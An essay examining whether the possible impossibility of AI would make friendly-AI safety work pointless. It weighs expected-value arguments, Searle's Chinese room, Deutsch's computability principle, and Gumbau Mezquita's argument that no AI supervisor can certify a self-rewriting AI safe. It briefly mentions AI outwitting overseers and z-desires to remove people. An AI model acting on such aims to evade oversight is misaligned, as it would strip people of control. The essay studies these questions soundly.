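# Whether AI is impossible, and what that would mean for the value of designing friendly AI

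## The objection, the reply and the terms they use

Friendly AI is highly capable artificial intelligence whose goals and effects are good for people. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the idea at near-book length in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), when no machine was close to being capable enough to require it. Much of what he described is now called alignment. "Safety work" is the broader term for research and design meant to make advanced AI friendly or to prevent the harm it could do. Critics have long objected that if nobody can build a machine that matches human intelligence, nobody needs to make one safe, and the work is wasted.

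Critics usually argue that strong evidence against the feasibility of machine intelligence would make work on friendly AI a waste. Defenders usually reply that the value of this work depends on both the chance that someone can build such a machine and the size of the harm it could do, so a modest chance of enormous harm may justify a good deal of work. They add that the chance is not small anyway. They reason that brains are intelligent physical objects, so physics allows intelligence, and artificial intelligence is therefore possible.

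The two parts of this reply are independent. The weighing argument is that even if AI may be impossible, that does not make the work a waste. The point about brains is meant to show that AI is possible. If that point were conclusive, there would be little need for the weighing argument, but a critic who finds a flaw in it must still answer the weighing argument.

Spelled out, the objection looks like this:

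1. Safety work pays only if someone builds the kind of AI it aims to make safe.
2. There is, or could be, strong evidence that nobody can build that kind of AI.
3. Work that does not pay is a waste.
4. So nobody should do safety work.

Each line leaves something to settle:

- For (1), whether the work has any use in a world where highly capable AI never arrives.
- For (2), what "can" means, and how good the evidence is.
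- For (3), whether to judge waste by how things turned out or by what people could reasonably expect beforehand.
- For (4), how unlikely AI has to be before the conclusion follows.

The words "or could be" in (2) weaken the objection. If strong evidence merely could turn up one day, it follows only that people should stop when it does, and most people who work on AI safety could accept that without changing their plans. The objection has force only if the evidence already exists. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of arguments against worrying about AI, describes sceptics who make the stronger claim that the AI in question is completely impossible, so preparing for it is unnecessary. The survey includes the reply that much of present-day AI would have looked impossible a generation ago. This is a good reason to be cautious about claims of impossibility, but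 it cannot show that any particular one is false. The survey also includes a reply to (1), that today's AI and the AI of the far future share many technical problems, so work on them can be useful before the latter exists.

### Friendly AI and machine intelligence

Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "Friendly AI" means. Yudkowsky used the term for the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. This definition concerns outward behaviour and does not require any particular inner design, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. In one of his examples, a perfectly friendly traffic controller sends cars down whichever side of the road in fact produces fewer accidents.

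The definition also sets a minimum ability but no maximum. It covers every system that can really plan, including machines far beyond human ability, so Yudkowsky ruled out safety methods that work only while the AI is unintelligent or misinformed. He took the consequences of success and of failure to be "arbitrarily large", depending on how powerful the AI becomes, which is why the defender's calculation includes such great harm. Because the minimum is low, a critic who proved that no machine can far surpass people would rule out only the most extreme cases, not the less capable planners.

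"Machine intelligence" is likewise defined by behaviour, as the ability of an artefact to do what intelligent people do. Kaj Sotala, a Finnish writer on AI, similarly defined human-level intelligence in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered* (2007) as a mind roughly capable of learning and doing the things that humans can learn and do. He observed that a calculator multiplies faster than anyone alive, but no manager would hire one to be trained as an accountant. The *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published Yudkowsky's 2001 text when it had a different name, extends the same idea to machines more intelligent than humans. Such a machine must achieve goals more effectively than humans can and in a wider range of environments, including social ones.

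If intelligence is judged by behaviour, AI does not require consciousness. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) argue that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences, much as a chess program need not be conscious to win. They conclude that the well-known arguments of philosophers such as John Searle and J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose are not objections to AI in this sense. This seems right about Searle, who denied that running a program is enough for understanding. But Lucas and Penrose argued that human mathematicians can do something no computer can, which is a claim about performance, so their arguments cannot be dismissed on this ground.

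### Weighing the chance against the harm

The second step of the exchange relies on expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a train ticket costs £100 and the buyer can make it refundable for another £15. If there is a one-in-five chance that the trip falls through, the expected loss on a non-refundable ticket is 0.2 × £100, or £20, so the £15 is worth paying. The trip will probably go ahead and the buyer won't need the refund, but paying for the option is still sensible unless the chance of cancelling is below 15 per cent.

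Premise (3) corresponds to the trips that went ahead. If AI proves impossible, safety work would be like the unused refund, unnecessary as things turned out but possibly still the right choice at the time. A critic can accept this example and still say that the chance of AI is far below whatever figure corresponds to the 15 per cent. The example also leaves out the probability that the precaution works. A refund is certain to work when someone claims it, whereas safety work may fail to make AI any safer even if AI arrives.

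Defenders of the weighing argument differ widely in how strongly they state it. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his earlier article about the singularity, the prospect of machines designing ever more intelligent machines. Drew McDermott had said that environmental catastrophe followed by nuclear war deserved more attention, and Daniel Dennett had said the same of our dependence on the internet. Chalmers replied that a topic can be important even if another is more important. He thought that if there is even a 1 per cent chance of a singularity in the next century, it is "pretty clearly a good idea" for a hundred or so people to be thinking hard about it now. He conceded that their thinking might not improve the outcome, but added that nobody could judge that without first doing a good bit of thinking.

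Yampolskiy (2021) makes a related argument in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey with the same title as the one he later wrote with Ambartsoumean. He says that most people who call superintelligence impossible actually give it a very small probability, seldom zero, and that multiplying even the tiniest probability by "the infinite value of the Universe" gives a result that counts against their position.

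Chalmers and Yampolskiy make very different arguments. Chalmers asks for a hundred people to work on a one-in-a-hundred chance, and most public bodies would recognise that reasoning from planning for floods or epidemics. Yampolskiy's argument would justify any amount of work on any probability above zero, and would equally support any other project that someone could connect, however faintly, with the fate of the universe. Rejecting Yampolskiy's appeal to infinite value does not refute Chalmers's case for a hundred people. Yampolskiy's remark about the sceptics is still useful without his multiplication, because if "impossible" in practice means "very improbable", there is a probability to argue about.

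### Why brains come into it

The third step rests on physicalism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical or wholly determined by the physical. On this view, two people who were alike in every physical detail could not differ in what they think or how intelligent they are. If physicalism is true, then since people are intelligent, some arrangement of matter is enough for intelligence. It does not follow that people could build such an arrangement, in silicon or anything else, or that they could improve on it.

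Defenders often go on to the second of these. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (Muehlhauser and Bostrom 2014) describes the human level of intelligence as an evolutionary accident, a small basecamp on a mountainside that rises far above it. Human brains are evidence that intelligence can reach the human level, but the claim that it can go far beyond that needs a separate argument.

### The history of the exchange

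Alan Turing listed and answered objections to machine intelligence in his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, half a century before the phrase "friendly AI" appeared. Yampolskiy names Turing's list as a forerunner of his own list. One of the objections is the hope that machines cannot think because the consequences would be too dreadful. Turing did not consider it substantial enough to need refuting.

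By 2007 the question had become whether to prepare for AI. The second objection on Sotala's list is that extrapolating graphs does not show that we will have AI in the future. He replied mostly with engineering evidence. Processing power was growing, brain scanning was improving, and one team had already run one second of a simulation as complex as half a mouse brain. If copying the brain failed, researchers could still try simulated evolution, which might produce a mind that nobody understood. Sotala granted that nothing is ever certain, but he considered these factors "heavy enough to make the issue worth our attention". To the separate objection that it was too early to start, he replied that researchers take decades to develop a habit of caution unless a catastrophe shocks them into it.

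*Singularity Objections* (2008), a list Thomas McCabe posted to the SL4 mailing list in January 2008, gives the same answer almost word for word and adds some one-line rebuttals. To the charge that AI is something out of a science-fiction film, McCabe answered that rockets to the moon were too, until 1969. The two lists evidently had a common origin, because a commenter in a later thread, *Questions for a Friendly AI FAQ*, refers to "my and Tom McCabe's Singularity FAQ". The commenter admits that the pair gathered plenty of questions but "never really managed to write very good answers". That seems fair on feasibility. The lists contain reasons to expect AI and an appeal to uncertainty, but no estimate of how uncertain one should be or how much work the uncertainty would justify.

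The argument from brains appears in its shortest form in a 2014 thread on the discussion site LessWrong, *What if Strong AI is just not possible?* Someone planning a science-fiction story had asked for the best reasons why AI might be impossible. Yudkowsky's entire reply was "Then you wouldn't exist. Next question?" One reader asked how one gets from no AI to no humans, and another thought the answer rude. Others filled in the missing steps, and one of them wrote that brains are an existence proof unless some form of dualism (the view that minds involve something beyond the physical) is true. One participant objected that our existence shows only that intelligence can evolve, not that anyone can make it. Another asked whether the question was about impossibility in principle or about what our civilisation will ever build.

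Much of the later resistance has been about timing and priorities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, asked participants how far they agreed that human-level AI "is too far away to be worth worrying about". This is a weaker claim than impossibility, and defenders reply that the case for preparing never depended on AI being close. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* makes this point on behalf of Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* states that it does not predict an imminent breakthrough. The complaint about priorities dates back to at least 2017, when MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* interpreted the main concern of a talk by Maciej Cegłowski as being that worry about long-term hazards may distract people from the misuse of AI in the near term.

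In *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, published on his site Pluralistic in April 2026, the novelist and technology industry critic Cory Doctorow wrote that he does not think AI is intelligent or that the current statistical techniques will lead to intelligence. He called worrying about what to do if it becomes intelligent "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". He had just shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning. By Doctorow's account, Bengio insisted several times that the mere possibility of disaster made it wildly irresponsible not to act. Doctorow's title likens this reply to Pascal's wager.

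Doctorow's doubt is narrower than premise (2). It concerns present techniques, and somebody could share it while expecting other techniques to succeed. His charge of distraction reflects his view that people should worry instead about workers losing their jobs to software that cannot do them, and about corporations too powerful to regulate. Bengio wants AI built as an international digital public good, open to audit and safe. Doctorow also wants international digital public goods, to loosen the hold of American technology companies. He ended by proposing that people build those first and then work on Bengio's problem if it still exists. If he is right that the two projects overlap that much, premise (1) is false for at least some of the work, because part of it would be useful even if intelligent machines never came.

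## What "AI is impossible" can mean

People who say that AI is impossible may mean "impossible" in a stronger or weaker sense. Logic or the laws of nature might rule out AI altogether, or only AI on digital computers. People might lack the ability or the money to build it, or the time to build it before some date, or they might choose never to build it. People may also differ over what kind of AI is impossible: a conscious machine, a machine with human-level general ability, one more able than any human, or one able to do great harm.

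The objection to safety work needs a particular combination of these meanings. Safety work is pointless if nobody can build a machine able to do great harm, by any route, at any time people have reason to care about. If the claim omits any of these conditions, some of the danger remains, and some safety work is still worth doing.

### The kinds of machine in question

The best-known argument about conscious machines is Searle's Chinese room thought experiment. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules that tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, based only on their shapes. The people outside think of one batch as a story, another as questions about it, and the symbols he hands back as his answers. In time his answers become indistinguishable from a native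 speaker's, yet he still does not understand a word. A computer running those rules as a program has nothing that he lacks, so Searle concluded that it understands nothing either, and that running a program is never enough for understanding.

Searle used "strong AI" to mean the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, which he argued against. Other people, including many in the LessWrong thread *What if Strong AI is just not possible?*, use the term for a machine about as versatile as a person, and this has caused some confusion. Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't show that such a machine is impossible, because it assumes that the program works perfectly.

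In a 2014 review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the New York Review of Books, however, Searle wrote that the prospect of computers rising up and killing us "is not a real danger". *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"* (Hibbard, 2014) quotes his claim that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle accepted that an unconscious computer can fly a plane or win at chess. But he thought that we need not worry about a malicious motive unless it is real, and that only a conscious being can have a real one.

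The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, grants for the sake of argument that machines have no real desires. He calls whatever plays the same role in them a "z-desire", with z for zombie. For example, a chess program that adjusts how it values positions by playing many fast games against itself may come to favour putting both rooks on the c-file in certain positions, although no programmer told it to. Even if this is only a z-desire, the program still moves its rooks there. A z-desire to get rid of people who are in the way would also have the same results as a real one. Häggström adds that Searle himself admitted that a program might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain.

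Häggström is right about this. Whether a machine's motives are real might matter to a court deciding whether to blame it, but people clear minefields even though landmines have no motives. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, Forumite (2022) asked whether many people were wasting their time on AI if Searle was right. One reader replied that Searle's arguments were "just not that relevant" to the work, and quoted Chalmers in support. Even a proof that no machine can be conscious would not change the case for safety work, though it would bear on other questions, such as whether people could wrong a machine by switching it off.

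The claim that machines cannot have general intelligence gives the objection more support. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is impossible, and they dismiss as hyperbole the fear that hyperintelligent machines will "switch off" mankind. They accept that computers can run partial models of complex systems, including large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind today's chatbots. They also accept that LLMs are very effective in software engineering if someone reviews the output carefully. But they deny that any program could reproduce everything a human mind can do. Whether this makes safety work pointless depends on how much damage a machine could do with only some of a human mind's abilities. A machine that could design a pathogen would be dangerous even if it could do nothing else. Software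 without general intelligence already does harm, and criminals can also do the careful review that makes LLMs effective.

Other writers doubt that "general intelligence" means anything definite enough to be possible or impossible. When a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model in 2023, people largely agreed about what the model had done but, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), disagreed about whether that counted as general intelligence.

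Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that not even people have general intelligence. Many regard Magnus Carlsen as the greatest chess player of all time, but he is good only by human standards, since it is not hard to write a program that plays far better. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Elon Musk have objected that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

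Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, puts the doubt into mathematics. On this account, "system A has general intelligence" is incomplete until the speaker names four things:

- a family of tasks, T
- a probability distribution over those tasks, μ, which fixes how often each comes up
- a measure of performance, Π
- a budget, B, of computing power, memory, data and time

For breadth, Majumdar's definition requires a system to reach a set score on at least a share 1 − δ of the tasks drawn from the mix μ. Suppose δ is 10 per cent and a system succeeds on at least 90 per cent of tasks, as required. If 11 per cent of the mix is then replaced with a single task that the system always fails, it succeeds on 89 per cent at most and no longer counts as general, although the system has not changed. Majumdar concludes that a claim about AGI that does not specify the mix of tasks is undefined rather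 than false.

Defining AGI as the ability to solve any problem does not help, because no algorithm can solve some problems, such as working out for every possible program whether it will ever stop (the halting problem). This is the only kind of AI that logic rules out, but nobody needs to fear it, and nobody supposes that people can solve every problem either.

None of this supports the objection to safety work. If "AGI" is undefined, then "AGI is impossible" is as empty as "AGI is coming", and a machine does not have to be strictly general to be dangerous. Goldfeder and colleagues point out that humanity is "quite useful" without general intelligence, so AI could be powerful without it too. Chalmers showed how to do without the word "intelligence" in his original 2010 article. He starts with an ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, since a good enough programmer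 can write a program that is even better at programming. He then asks whether large enough gains in that ability would bring gains in another that people have reason to care about, such as doing science or creating weapons. He admits that the answer is not obvious and may differ from one ability to another. But because the question is about specific abilities, a critic cannot dismiss it by saying that general intelligence is undefined.

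A critic might also accept human-level machines and deny only that any machine could go far beyond us. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He finds it not very plausible that human intelligence is already at a limit, or at a local peak with no easy path higher. Even if it were, people might still run human-level machines in large numbers. One participant in the LessWrong thread imagined a million simulated brains with direct links between them. Another reasonably asked why direct links would be so much better than email, but a million simulated brains could do a great deal even if they communicated only by email.

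If AI could never exceed human intelligence, safety work would still be useful, but it might be easier. If no machine could ever outwit the people overseeing it, some of the methods that Yudkowsky ruled out for intelligent machines might be good enough.

### The strength of the claim

Suppose a critic claims, as the objection requires, that nobody can build a machine able to do great harm. How much of the safety work would be pointless depends on why such a machine supposedly can't be built.

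| Obstacle to a dangerous machine | Would safety work be idle? |
|---|---|
| Logic or the laws of nature | Yes |
| The limits of digital computers | Not if some other hardware would do |
| The limits of human makers | Only if they still hold when people have machines to help them |
| Cost | Only while the cost stays too high |
| Time (nobody can do it before a given date) | Only if the work can wait |
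| People's choice not to build it | No, since someone has to keep them to it |

"AI is impossible" can mean that the laws of nature exclude it, as they exclude a perpetual motion machine. A device that kept doing work without a source of energy would violate the conservation of energy, so an engineer can reject the design without finding the fault in it. More money would not help, and nobody needs to plan for such a machine being built. One participant in the LessWrong thread observed that when people find out that something is impossible, they have generally found a principle that prevents it. The same participant asked what principle could prevent strong AI without also preventing brains and computers, both of which exist. Anyone who claims that AI is impossible in this sense needs to answer that question.

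Another participant gave the example of running Google on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed in the nineteenth century but never finished. With unlimited storage and time, such a machine could in theory carry out any computation that a modern computer can, but in practice it would be far too slow. The participant suggested that minds might likewise be computable in theory, but that practical constraints might prevent anyone from building one on different hardware. AI would then be infeasible, though not impossible in principle.

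But the example also shows how such an obstacle can disappear. Google runs on hardware that nobody in Babbage's day could have made. Someone who said in 1850 that a worldwide search engine was impossible would have been right about every machine then available, but better hardware made the claim false without any change in the laws of nature. An argument that AI would take too many resources has to cover future machines as well as present ones.

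Digital computers may also be the wrong hardware. A third participant speculated that biological cells might be very well suited to the computation intelligence requires. If so, people could still try to create strong AI by cultivating cells. Chalmers answers Lucas, Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus in a similar way. Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, and Dreyfus that it does not work by following symbolic rules. But Penrose accepts that the brain is a mechanical system, and Dreyfus can too, so their arguments give no reason to think people could not build artificial systems that use the same processes.

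Searle made much the same concession in 1980. He said he had no real objection to the suggestion that future devices might have whatever causal processes thinking requires, except that it made strong AI trivial. It may be trivial as a theory of the mind, but a machine made of cells could still be dangerous. Safety work on it would look different, since its makers might have little freedom in designing it and could not copy it as easily as a program.

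If growing a brain counts as making an AI, it is hard to say where to stop. One participant said that a person conceived by artificial insemination is "technically a Strong AI". Another asked what was artificial about her, when people had only found a new way to bring the same cells together. The objection is fair, and human births do not refute "AI is impossible". Her parents and doctors brought her into existence, but nobody designed the way her brain works, and she is not an artefact. She also cannot examine her own neurons and improve them. Chalmers calls biological reproduction the standard method of creating human-level intelligence, but notes that, since better sex does not produce cleverer babies, it is not obviously a method people can extend.

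The cultivated brain is somewhere between her and a computer. Whether its makers could enlarge it, copy it or connect it to others matters more than whether it should be called "AI", because if they could, they would have a safety problem either way.

When Landgrebe and Smith call AGI "mathematically impossible", they mean that nobody can obtain the equations and starting conditions needed to compute a brain's behaviour. They are strict materialists, and they do not say that the behaviour would be uncomputable for someone who had both, although the phrase sounds like a claim about logic. A brain has roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith do not believe that people will ever have an adequate model of the whole, whether they work it out themselves or use the optimisation methods that produce LLMs.

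This claim is about the limits of human makers, and it covers only one way of making something intelligent. Growing a brain from cells does not require a mathematical model of the brain, any more than having a child does. Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right about computers, people might still be able to make something highly intelligent.

A claim about when AI will arrive is easily mistaken for a claim about whether it is possible. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at more than one half. A reader who remembered only the first statement might have counted him as a sceptic. If AI is possible but far off, people can put off safety work only if they are confident that they can finish it in the time left when they start.

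People might be able to create AI and still not do it. Chalmers calls the things that would stop them "defeaters", and his examples are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. One commenter in the LessWrong thread suggested that no civilisation clever enough to create strong AI would be stupid enough to do it, and another replied that a single rogue team might be enough. If people do hold back because they believe AI is dangerous, safety research may well be part of the reason they believe it. Their restraint would then be a poor argument for giving up the research, much as a low number of measles cases is a poor argument for giving up vaccination.

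### The claim that friendly AI is impossible

Some critics hold that people can build AI but cannot make it friendly. This resembles the claim that AI is impossible but has very different practical consequences. People can ignore AI if nobody can build it, but if they can build it and never make it safe, they should not build it and have a strong interest in stopping others from doing so.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues for a version of this using Rice's theorem (1953), a result in the theory of computation. The theorem concerns properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their code looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has that property. Safety is such a property, so no algorithm can be a perfect safety checker.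 To see why, suppose a program runs a computation and then, if the computation ever finishes, does something harmful. The program is unsafe exactly if the computation finishes, so a checker that was right about every program of this kind would solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

Gumbau Mezquita then considers an AI that rewrites itself. For essentially the same reason, no algorithm can tell in general whether the next version will be safe, even if the present one has been certified as safe. Having a second AI supervise the first does not help, because any AI able to audit a general AI would have to be general itself and would need its own supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped evolving can keep its safety certificate, and that such a system is no longer general.

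The natural reply is that engineers don't need a checker that works on every program, because they can choose to build a system they are able to check. Gumbau Mezquita reports that Melo and colleagues (2025) propose restricting AI to finite systems that are certain to halt, so that someone could in principle check them exhaustively. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can verify one fixed system at one moment, though this may take impractically long. But he argues that the guarantee has to cover whatever the system later turns itself into.

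That answer works only if the makers let the system rewrite itself freely. They could forbid it to rewrite itself, or accept only changes that come with a proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita sees such restrictions as sacrifices, and perhaps they are, but a restricted system might still be extremely capable, whether or not it counted as "general". The argument is also about proof, and Gumbau Mezquita allows that an AI could be safe even if nobody could prove it. So the argument shows at most that people could never be certain that an AI that freely rewrites itself would stay friendly.

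Even if friendly AI were impossible, safety work in the broad sense would still have a purpose, because it includes preventing the harm that AI could do. Researchers would have to establish that AI could not be made friendly, persuade companies and governments of this, and find ways to check that nobody was building it anyway. They would be trying to get people to choose not to build AI, because nothing else would prevent it.

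## The argument that brains are physical, so intelligence can be built

Yudkowsky's answer in the 2014 thread *What if Strong AI is just not possible?* was that if AI were impossible, "you wouldn't exist". The joke leaves out most of the argument, which in full is roughly this:

1. Human intelligence exists.
2. A physical system, the human brain, produces it.
3. What one physical system does, another system with the same relevant features can also do.
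4. People could, at least in principle, make a system with those features.
5. So artificial intelligence is possible.

Nobody needs to dispute (1) if we judge intelligence by behaviour. Dualists deny (2). People who think intelligence depends on living tissue accept (3) but say that nothing else has the relevant features. People who think intelligence can evolve but that nobody can make it deny (4).

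The word "possible" in (5) could stand for any of these claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Some artefact could be intelligent.
- A digital computer could be intelligent.
- People could build such a computer at a cost they could bear.

Physicalism alone supports at most the claim that some artefact could be intelligent, such as an atom-for-atom copy of a person. It does not guarantee that a computer could be intelligent, because the laws of physics might involve quantities that no program can calculate. It also does not show that building an intelligent artefact is practical, since some physical things, such as the Sun, are beyond our ability to build.

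The claim that some artefact could be intelligent is of little use to defenders of safety work, because that artefact might be a duplicate of a person, which would be no more dangerous than the original. A program would be easier to copy, speed up and improve, so it matters whether a digital computer could be intelligent.

### Dualism

Some forms of dualism are compatible with the argument. Chalmers is a dualist who holds that consciousness is something beyond the physical facts. But he also thinks that the brain works mechanically, and that a machine with the right organisation would be conscious too.

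The dualism that threatens (2) is the kind associated with Descartes, in which a nonphysical mind acts on the brain and changes what the person says and does. Even this kind would rule out AI only if people could never create the nonphysical part or imitate its effects. Chalmers treats this objection as perhaps the most important one left once he has answered Searle, Penrose and the others. He sees little evidence for such a mind and little reason to think its effects could not be imitated, but he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

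An example in his reply to critics suggests what evidence for dualism could have looked like. It involves creatures who live in a computer simulation, and whose minds run as separate programs from the one that simulates their surroundings. If they looked inside one another's heads, they would find nothing that controlled their behaviour, and they would probably become dualists. We find brains inside our heads, and injuries and drugs that affect the brain also affect how well people think.

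A dualist can answer that damaging the brain is like damaging a radio, which spoils the music even though the music comes from somewhere else. But a radio has to pick up a signal, and the brain would too. If a nonphysical mind moved the body, some neurons would have to fire when physics and chemistry alone would not have made them fire. Nobody has found neurons doing this, though nobody can yet watch a whole brain closely enough to rule it out.

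People who believe in souls can still accept that machines could have them. If every child gets a soul, parents create beings with souls without knowing how. One participant in the LessWrong thread inferred that researchers would just need to discover which properties of a body attract a soul. To reject this, a critic would have to claim that souls attach to human children but never to anything people design. Another participant imagined such a rule, and added that any attempt to get around it would summon the fictional monster Cthulhu.

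A rule of this kind isn't contradictory, but it needs evidence. Many people may still believe something like it. A third participant offered odds of more than four to one that a stranger in a business suit, in a coffee shop well away from San Francisco, would say that nobody could ever simulate a brain on a computer. Defenders who start from physicalism are relying on a premise that much of the public may reject.

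### Dependence on biological material

The philosopher Ned Block agreed with Searle that a program could copy a brain's behaviour and still lack a mind, and some philosophers hold that only living things can be conscious. A simulated rainstorm illustrates their point, since it gets nothing wet. Chalmers agrees that a simulation loses some properties, such as wetness, but points out that it keeps others, since a simulated computer is a computer. A simulation keeps the properties that depend on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever the parts are made of.

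If we judge intelligence by what a system does, a simulation of intelligence seems to be intelligent, just as a simulated calculation is a real calculation, although simulated water makes nothing wet. A proof found by a simulated mathematician is a real proof, and a bridge built to a simulated engineer's plans would stand up as well as any other.

This still assumes that something other than living tissue can do a neuron's job. Chalmers imagines replacing the neurons in a brain one at a time with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the originals would. At each stage the rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the person behaves the same way, even when no living cells are left in the brain. He uses this thought experiment to argue that consciousness would survive the change, which is controversial. But his description of the parts guarantees that behaviour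 would survive, so the only doubt about behaviour is whether anyone could make such parts.

The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, one of the critics Chalmers answered, objected that neurons adapt to new situations and so are not fixed components. Artificial neurons would have to adapt in the same way, which makes them harder to design but is no reason to think that only biological material could do it. One participant in the LessWrong thread said that researchers were already developing implants that imitate small parts of the brain, but conceded that these were not the parts with the most interesting functions.

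Intelligence might depend on more than what a brain is made of. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen stressed having a body, and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn stressed culture. Chalmers replied that an AI could have both. Its makers could give it a robotic body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain's surroundings along with the brain. Simulating the surroundings would take more computing power, but it raises no new question of principle.

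If intelligence turned out to require living cells, people could still grow it. But one participant in the thread warned against ruling out electronics and then continuing to assume the speed that only electronics had made plausible. AI that depended on living cells would therefore be a good deal less alarming.

### Whether a computer could do what a brain does

A brain could be entirely physical and still do something that no digital computer can. To show that a digital computer could be intelligent, and not just that some artefact could be, defenders also need the premise that the relevant physics is computable. This means a step-by-step procedure could, given enough time and memory, work out what the brain will do, or at least how probable each possibility is.

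The Church–Turing thesis does not establish this premise, although people often try to derive the premise from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives a common version, that a Turing machine can carry out every effective computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that follows a fixed table of rules. A computation is "effective" if a person could carry it out by following a finite number of exact instructions, as in long division. The thesis leaves open whether such computations can reproduce everything a brain or a thunderstorm does.

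The philosopher Jack Copeland calls it the "Church–Turing fallacy" to infer from the Church–Turing thesis that mental processes are computable. The mistake is easy to make. The blog post *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?* describes a perfect example in its writer's own entry on artificial intelligence in an encyclopedia of the philosophy of science. Pigliucci (2013) complains that people who believe the mind is computational often cite the thesis as if it amounted to a mathematical proof.

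Defenders need a premise closer to the one David Deutsch (1985) proposed as a principle of physics in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*. Under this principle, a single universal computer could perfectly simulate any "finitely realizable" physical system, which includes any object that people can experiment on. The simulation is perfect if no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the system. The computer must also work "by finite means", so that each step involves only a finite part of the machine and follows a rule that someone could write down in full.

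Deutsch's principle is about objects, including brains, rather than methods, and it is more demanding than the original thesis. In classical physics, quantities such as position vary continuously, so even one rolling ball has more possible states than there are finite descriptions to feed into a Turing machine. The machine could approximate the ball as closely as anyone liked, but never simulate it perfectly.

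Unlike a theorem, the principle could turn out to be false. It is logically possible for nature to contain a device that solves the halting problem, which no Turing machine can do. Deutsch points out that people could test a theory that predicted such a device by running programs on an ordinary computer and looking for one that stopped after the device had indicated that it never would.

Deutsch then described a universal quantum computer and showed that quantum theory is compatible with the principle. His machine could perfectly simulate any physical system whose state space has a finite number of dimensions. As evidence that real systems are like this, he cited a result from the physics of black holes. If the result is right, the number of distinguishable states of whatever lies inside a surface of area A is at most

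N = exp(Ac³ / 4ħG)

where c is the speed of light, ħ is the reduced Planck constant and G is the gravitational constant. For a sphere with a radius of ten centimetres, about the size of a human head, the exponent is roughly 10⁶⁸. The number of states is absurdly large but finite, which is all the principle requires. A process can evidently be computable and still be far beyond any computer that people could build, at least if they insist on simulating all of it.

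Intelligence would not necessarily require a quantum computer. Deutsch's machine can do some tasks faster than an ordinary computer, but it cannot compute any mathematical function that a Turing machine cannot, and an ordinary computer can calculate the probabilities of the quantum machine's results, however slowly. The simulation does not have to be perfect either. A small error might lead a simulated person to order tea when the original would have ordered coffee, but that would not make the simulated person less intelligent. An approximation is good enough if it behaves as some intelligent person might, though Landgrebe and Smith doubt that people could ever create even that.

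In 1985 Deutsch thought physicists would have to understand the universe better before they could settle whether nature obeys his principle. In a 2012 essay, abridged on the Oxford Martin School's website (2012), he wrote that AGI "must be possible" because the universality of computation follows from the known laws of physics. He also wrote that the field had made no progress in six decades. That judgement is now out of date, but his argument that AGI is possible never depended on it.

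The essay is more confident than the paper, perhaps too confident. The known laws of physics may be incomplete, and other researchers have pointed out that the basic rules of quantum theory do not by themselves exclude uncomputable processes. But nobody has found a physical process that computes something a Turing machine cannot, so a critic who thinks the brain contains one is proposing a new discovery in physics.

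Penrose proposes that the brain uses a physical process that computers cannot simulate. If he is right, digital computers may never match us. Selmer Bringsjord similarly argued, in his commentary on Chalmers, that people have abilities beyond any Turing machine and that AI does not. Chalmers doubts that people have such abilities, but he answers both Penrose and Bringsjord that if they do have them, engineers might use the same natural processes to build AI.

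He added that even an ordinary computer might help to build a machine that used uncomputable processes. The theory of computation limits what a computer can work out from its own resources and digital inputs, but a computer that could also observe and manipulate the outside world might direct the machine's assembly.

### From evolving to making

Our existence proves that intelligence can evolve. The participant in the LessWrong thread who doubted that anyone could build it suggested that human brains may be unable to design anything more complex than themselves. Another participant suggested that we might get stuck because building AI requires advanced tools, and those tools require advanced understanding that may be beyond the human brain. Computers may not have the same limits, but someone has to understand enough to program them.

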